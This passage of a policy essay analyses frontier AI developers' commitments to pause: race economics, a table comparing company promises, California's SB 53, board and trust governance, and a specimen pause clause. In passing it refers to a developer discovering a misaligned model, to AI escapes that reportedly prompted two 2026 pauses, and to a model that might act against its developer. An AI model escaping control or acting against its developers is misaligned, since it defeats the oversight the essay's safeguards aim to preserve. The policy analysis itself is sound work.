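This account of the example is more hopeful than most, because the leader would pause out of self-interest and the rival might stop on catching up, without any agreement or law. But the rival has to believe the danger is real, and the danger has to be very large for profit alone to justify stopping. Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 40 percent a year, and keeping pace with safety research makes them grow by 20 percent. In the simplest version of the model, where the risk is constant, both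 firms do better by keeping pace only if the disaster rate from racing is above 0.2 a year, or about an 18 percent chance within the year. A company that also cared about people other than its shareholders would slow down at a far lower risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) helps explain why the bar is so high. Its model separates the commercial prize for arriving first from the other reasons to go fast. In the main case, removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination. The figure falls to 69 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25 percent, and to 44 percent on average if the case where the contest is removed last is also counted. A company that pauses alone leaves the prize in place and makes it easier for its rival to win.

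Investors add to the pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of which run for years. A company with commitments that large needs to keep its customers, whatever its researchers have found. The paper argues that a company that stops alone could lose its place among the leaders without reducing the danger to anyone. Based on Gan's figures, this claim seems too strong if the company uses the time for safety research and shares the results freely, but fair if it only stops for three months and then resumes.

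Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) makes a similar complaint about pauses in general, calling it a blunder to halt and then resume in a worse position. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post by someone pessimistic about alignment, calls using the entire US lead for safety "a hard sell". A commenter there describes the opposite hope, that a developer could race to build a frightening demonstration, rally world leaders with it, and only then use up its lead on safety. In the example, the developer already has its demonstration but has not persuaded the government with it.

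### The fourth month

The proposals differ less about the first three months than about what happens when they are over and the rival has caught up. Applied to the example, they lead to roughly these actions:

| | During the three months | In the fourth month, if the rival has not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **Alaga and Schuett** | Pause the related work and notify other developers | Stay paused until the model meets the safety thresholds |
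| **Clymer** | Publish the evidence, seek a joint pause and try to fix the problem | Stay in the race while near the front, and leave if the rival is pulling decisively ahead |
| **Greenblatt's Plan C** | Put much of the company's effort into safety | Carry on with whatever safeguards it has built |
| **MIRI's view** | Stop, and press governments for a halt | Stay stopped |

Clymer's row applies once AI has sped up software research threefold. Before that point, his plan has the company publish its evidence and keep building. Even afterwards, the company could not hand its research over to the misaligned model, because the model would fail his test of being as trustworthy as the people it replaced.

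Much of the disagreement stems from different views about how hard it is to align AI. If a few months of concentrated work would probably fix the model, using the lead for that work is clearly worthwhile, and the developer can resume competing with something useful to share. If the problem needs decades, as MIRI thinks it might, three months of work would make almost no difference, and the developer's evidence and example would be more useful than its research. A developer that has just found serious misalignment has some reason to move towards MIRI's view, but one misaligned model does not show that the problem is insoluble.

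Clymer and Greenblatt's proposal gives the company more freedom to respond to what it learns in those three months. But the company will then make its decision in the fourth month, when a rival is level with it and investors are asking when work will resume. Alaga and Schuett's rule is harder to weaken because the restart depends on safety thresholds rather than competitors' progress. If other developers don't follow the rule too, though, it could keep a careful company out of the race indefinitely.

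All of these plans also assume that the developer knows how large its lead is. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a time, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. In the example, the developer might be comparing its own unreleased model with the rival's public one. If the rival keeps its models private for two months before release, the developer's apparent three-month lead is really one month, and spending three months on safety would put it two months behind.

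## How the commitments compare and what makes one hold

The outside proposals differ most on what a developer should do once its lead has run out. The companies' own promises mostly leave this open, and a company can rewrite most of them before then. The table compares these promises, starting with the one OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all made in Seoul.

| Promise | Trigger | Action | Who judges | Exit condition | If the company breaks it |
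|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Safeguards cannot keep risk below the company's thresholds | Do not develop or release the model | The company | Safeguards bring the risk down | No penalty |
| **OpenAI's Charter, 2018** | A careful project comes close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist it | Not stated | None | No penalty |
| **Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026** | A model outgrows Anthropic's safeguards | Pause training or hold back release | Anthropic | Safeguards are ready, or the alarm was false | Report to the board |
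| **Anthropic's clear-lead promise, 2026** | Anthropic has a highly capable model and no competitor is close | Delay | Anthropic | Risk is contained, or the lead is gone | Internal investigation |
| **Anthropic's careful-competitors promise, 2026** | All competitors with such models can contain the risk | Delay | Anthropic | Anthropic matches them | Internal investigation |
| **OpenAI's adjustment clause, 2025** | A rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower safeguards, on four conditions | OpenAI's chief executive | None | No penalty |
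| **Google's clause on governments, 2025** | A model poses an unmitigated risk to the public | Aim to inform a government | Google | None | No penalty |

No promise in the table gives an outsider the final say on whether the trigger has occurred. The companies also control the wording of their promises. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish the new text on the day it takes effect. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and sends the new version to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name.

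The promises differ most in how they apply when other developers are careless. Under the Seoul text, a company commits to stop regardless. Anthropic's two promises to delay do not apply if a careless competitor is close behind, and OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards. Google would still aim to inform a government, but elsewhere in its framework it treats competitors' weak protections as a reason to accept more risk from its own models.

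No clause written since 2025 requires a company to protect the public better because others are failing to. At most, the company must explain its decision, as OpenAI must if it lowers its safeguards and Anthropic must if it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead. This seems backwards, since warnings and shared safeguards are most useful when competitors are careless.

### What the law can enforce

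The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects the framework has to cover, including thresholds, safeguards and security, but the list does not include what the developer will do if competitors or governments fail to act.

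The law also lets a company choose which document it will be held to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic announced a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it and said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI likewise files its Frontier Governance Framework and keeps the adjustment clause in its Preparedness Framework. Both companies' fallback commitments are therefore mostly outside the documents they prepared for California.

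California's attorney general might argue that the voluntary policies also count as frameworks under SB 53. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which describes the Responsible Scaling Policy well. But the companies would reply that they have already named the document that meets their duty.

Even a promise in a company's SB 53 compliance document would be easy to change. The company would have to publish a materially changed version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's consent. Anthropic wrote that the law ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", which is accurate, but companies can still abandon them openly. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause and gave its reasons. This would probably have satisfied SB 53 even if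 the promise had been in its compliance document.

The law is more useful against deception. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The rule also covers statements outside the compliance document, so Anthropic could break the law by claiming to follow Appendix A while secretly ignoring it.

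SB 53's penalty is small, though. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The law does not specify whether a breach that lasts 90 days is one violation or 90. It also does not apply where federal law overrides it.

The EU Code of Practice sets a higher standard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply, quotes the Code as committing signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework, meaning one that goes beyond best practice. A company that deleted most of its safeguards would struggle to show that its framework still met that standard. The European Commission, unlike California, can also order a company to restrict a model.

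But this standard depends on what the rest of the industry does. If every leading developer weakened its framework, weaker frameworks might still count as best practice. METR also notes that the Code does not prescribe the risk tiers or safeguards in its template, so companies can write their own. The template drops the requirement for robust security if a better model is already free to download. The Code would make an extreme rewrite difficult, but it probably wouldn't stop a company from removing a promise to pause that few of its competitors had made.

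### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows its directors to weigh stockholders' interests against the company's mission and the interests of people it affects. The directors can therefore accept an expensive pause, but nothing requires them to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that this legal form does not make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders, and gives that as a reason for creating the Trust.

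The Trust appoints and removes four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its members have no financial stake in the company, which makes it the best candidate to hold the company to an inconvenient commitment. It must approve any risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk, so it can block one way for the company to proceed. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy that grants this power.

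If the board insisted on a rewrite, the Trust could only try to replace directors, and it might not succeed. ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that a board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat and put the matter to an employee vote. The Trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven seats on its own. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

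One of the Trust's four seats was empty in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties under the rules in force before the stock market listing. He would have decided if the Trust's three directors had opposed a rewrite and the other three had supported it. The Trust's governing agreement was not public, so outsiders could not see how someone might dissolve the Trust.

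OpenAI's structure looks stronger on paper. Its nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the company. Under the agreement with California, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. OpenAI cannot end that agreement alone, so the committee's power is the only one described here that a company could not remove by editing its own policy. If management weakened the Preparedness Framework just before a release, the committee could still block the release.

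The agreement gives the committee a power but doesn't specify when the committee must use it. Anthropic has written down conditions that require it to act, but its board can delete them. A company that gave a committee this power and also set written conditions for using it would have a much firmer commitment than either company has now.

The power to intervene also does not guarantee that an intervention will succeed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, but any director who considers blocking a valuable release will remember the outcome.

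Many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. But Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

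### Shareholders

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave ordinary investors little formal control. The founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, which also lets them choose the three directors not chosen by the Trust. These investors could not vote out the board for pausing or stop it from dropping a promise to pause.

Shareholders can still sell their shares. According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back, analysts might call Anthropic slow and its quarterly earnings calls could become brutal. This pressure would grow during a pause and push the company towards rewriting a costly promise.

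Investors also had some warning of Anthropic's plans before they bought shares. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus indicates that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but will not otherwise limit the pace of frontier development on its own. An investor who relied on that could fairly complain about a year-long unilateral pause, though it did not prevent a six-week delay, which Amodei announced eleven days after the listing.

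### Staff and reputation

Employees often know about a broken promise before anyone else. Anthropic lets its employees report possible violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and gives its board quarterly updates on the reports. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. These measures help detect violations, but a company can avoid a violation by changing its policy before it acts.

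SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a substantial danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rule does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports.

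This protection depends partly on where a company puts its promise. Breaking a promise in the compliance framework is illegal, so a safety employee could report the broken promise alone. If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, the employee would normally need good reason to believe the company's conduct was dangerous or unlawful in some other way.

Staff can also threaten to leave, which a company that depends on a few hundred researchers has to take seriously. OpenAI employees made this threat in 2023 to get their fired chief executive reinstated, and they succeeded. This suggests that staff have great power over a company but will not always use it in support of caution.

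Bad publicity does not seem to have been a strong deterrent either. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause even though it knew critics would object. Williams and Freund prefer candour to a promise the company won't keep, and if many people agree, a company that honestly explains why it is dropping a promise may lose little respect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Each company that does so makes it less newsworthy when the next one follows.

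### How easily a company should be able to change a promise

There is a good case for letting companies revise their rules, because nobody knows in advance which dangers will matter. For example, if Anthropic had been unable to drop its 2023 rule on models that could copy themselves, it might have stopped for months over the wrong danger.

Rules written early can also miss dangers, such as the escapes that led to OpenAI's two pauses in 2026. Anthropic now considers lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what safety argument a developer should be able to make.

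The opposing case is that a company usually makes a promise when the trigger is far off and keeping the promise demands little. By the time the trigger is near, the company may have a valuable model, a close rival and investors who expect a release. Its leaders will then find it easiest to believe that the old rule was badly written, and they may be right. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether changing the rule is a sincere correction or an excuse, and the people making the change may not be able to either.

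A promise also does less good before it comes due if everyone expects the company to revise it. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he wanted these policies to create urgency, but staff have less reason to hurry if they think the company will move the deadline.

The case for binding rules and the case for flexibility conflict less than they seem to. Most of the argument for flexibility supports letting a company add new triggers or pause for reasons it did not foresee, and a binding rule can allow both. Changes that weaken a promise are the difficult ones. A company could allow those too, but have them take effect only after a waiting period long enough that it would have to decide before it knew exactly what it stood to gain.

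If Anthropic had already adopted a 180-day wait when it made its automated research threshold harder to meet in July 2026, the change would not have taken effect until early January 2027. The easier April test would still have applied in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, and the company might have had to make that announcement sooner.

The wait would also delay honest corrections, such as Anthropic's revision in May of a poorly targeted threshold for biological weapons. An outside evaluator could be allowed to waive the waiting period in such cases. Companies may also promise less if they know a promise will be hard to weaken. That is a drawback, but a modest promise that stays in force is worth more than an ambitious one that the company withdraws shortly before it applies.

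### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration that no company has adopted. It combines a time-limited pause, notice to authorities, a public statement and the sharing of findings.

1. **Trigger.** This clause applies if the outside evaluator named in this framework finds that one of our models has reached a critical capability threshold and that our safeguards are inadequate. It also applies if we deny the evaluator the access it needs to decide. Other developers' conduct makes no difference.
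2. **Pause.** Within 24 hours we will stop training, using and releasing the model, except for work to test it or make it safer. The pause lasts up to 90 days.
3. **Notice.** Within 72 hours we will send the test results and our plans to the US Commerce Department, California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office.
4. **Public statement.** Within 14 days we will announce the pause, the kind of danger and what we have asked governments to do. We will leave out only details that would help an attacker or that the law forbids us to publish.
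5. **Sharing.** Within 30 days we will give other frontier developers the test that revealed the danger and any safeguard that reduces it, unless the evaluator finds that a recipient could not keep the material secure.
6. **Exit.** The pause ends when the evaluator confirms that our safeguards are adequate, or after 90 days. If the 90 days run out first, we will publish the evaluator's assessment and our board's reasons at least seven days before resuming.
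7. **Changes.** We may strengthen this clause at any time. Any change that weakens it, including a change to this paragraph, takes effect 180 days after we publish it, unless the evaluator agrees to a shorter wait.

The company would put the clause in its SB 53 framework, which has to describe how the company updates it, so the 180-day wait would fit there. Ignoring the wait would arguably be a violation, though no court has ruled on this. A rich company could still decide to pay the fine. An agreement with a state attorney general, like the one OpenAI signed in 2025, would be harder to escape.

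Suppose **a rival releases an equal model without safeguards** 20 days into the company's pause. The clause still applies, so the company cannot use the release as a reason to resume. The authorities already have the company's test results and can ask whether the rival's model has the same dangerous ability. Within ten days, the rival will also have the test and any safeguard the company has found. This could help a great deal if the rival omitted safeguards because it did not know of the danger.

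The clause works less well if the rival knows and does not care. The value of the remaining 70 days then depends on the type of danger. Suppose the rival's model adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and a second unguarded model would add only 0.1 points because attackers already have the first. Withholding the second model for 70 days avoids about 0.02 points of risk (0.1 × 70/365). If the danger is instead that the company's own model might act against its developer, which would add 1 point whatever the rival does, the same 70 days avoid about 0.19 points.

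The company would lose customers at the same rate in both cases, so a better clause might let the evaluator shorten the pause if the only danger is misuse and an equally capable model is already freely available. That would bring back some of the reasoning in OpenAI's adjustment clause, but an outsider would decide whether it applied.

**A government is told and does nothing.** The company notifies three authorities by the third day and hears nothing back. It does not need a reply to continue the pause, publish its statement or share its findings. If one official ignores the warning, the other authorities still have it. By the fourteenth day, legislators and journalists can ask why nobody has acted. Google's current clause would not require the company to give notice, pause, publish a statement or share findings.

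On the ninetieth day, the clause lets the company resume work on a model it has publicly described as dangerous, even if it still has no adequate safeguards. The evaluator's assessment would embarrass the company, and the board would have to defend the decision under its own name, but neither would make the model safer.

Removing the time limit would solve that problem but create another. A company facing an indefinite pause would have a strong incentive to publish a weaker clause on the first day and wait out the 180 days, or to avoid making the promise at all. A longer limit, such as a year, would give governments more time to change their minds and researchers more time to find a fix. It would also be a far greater burden than the pauses of 2026, and no developer has yet shown that it would bear that burden alone.
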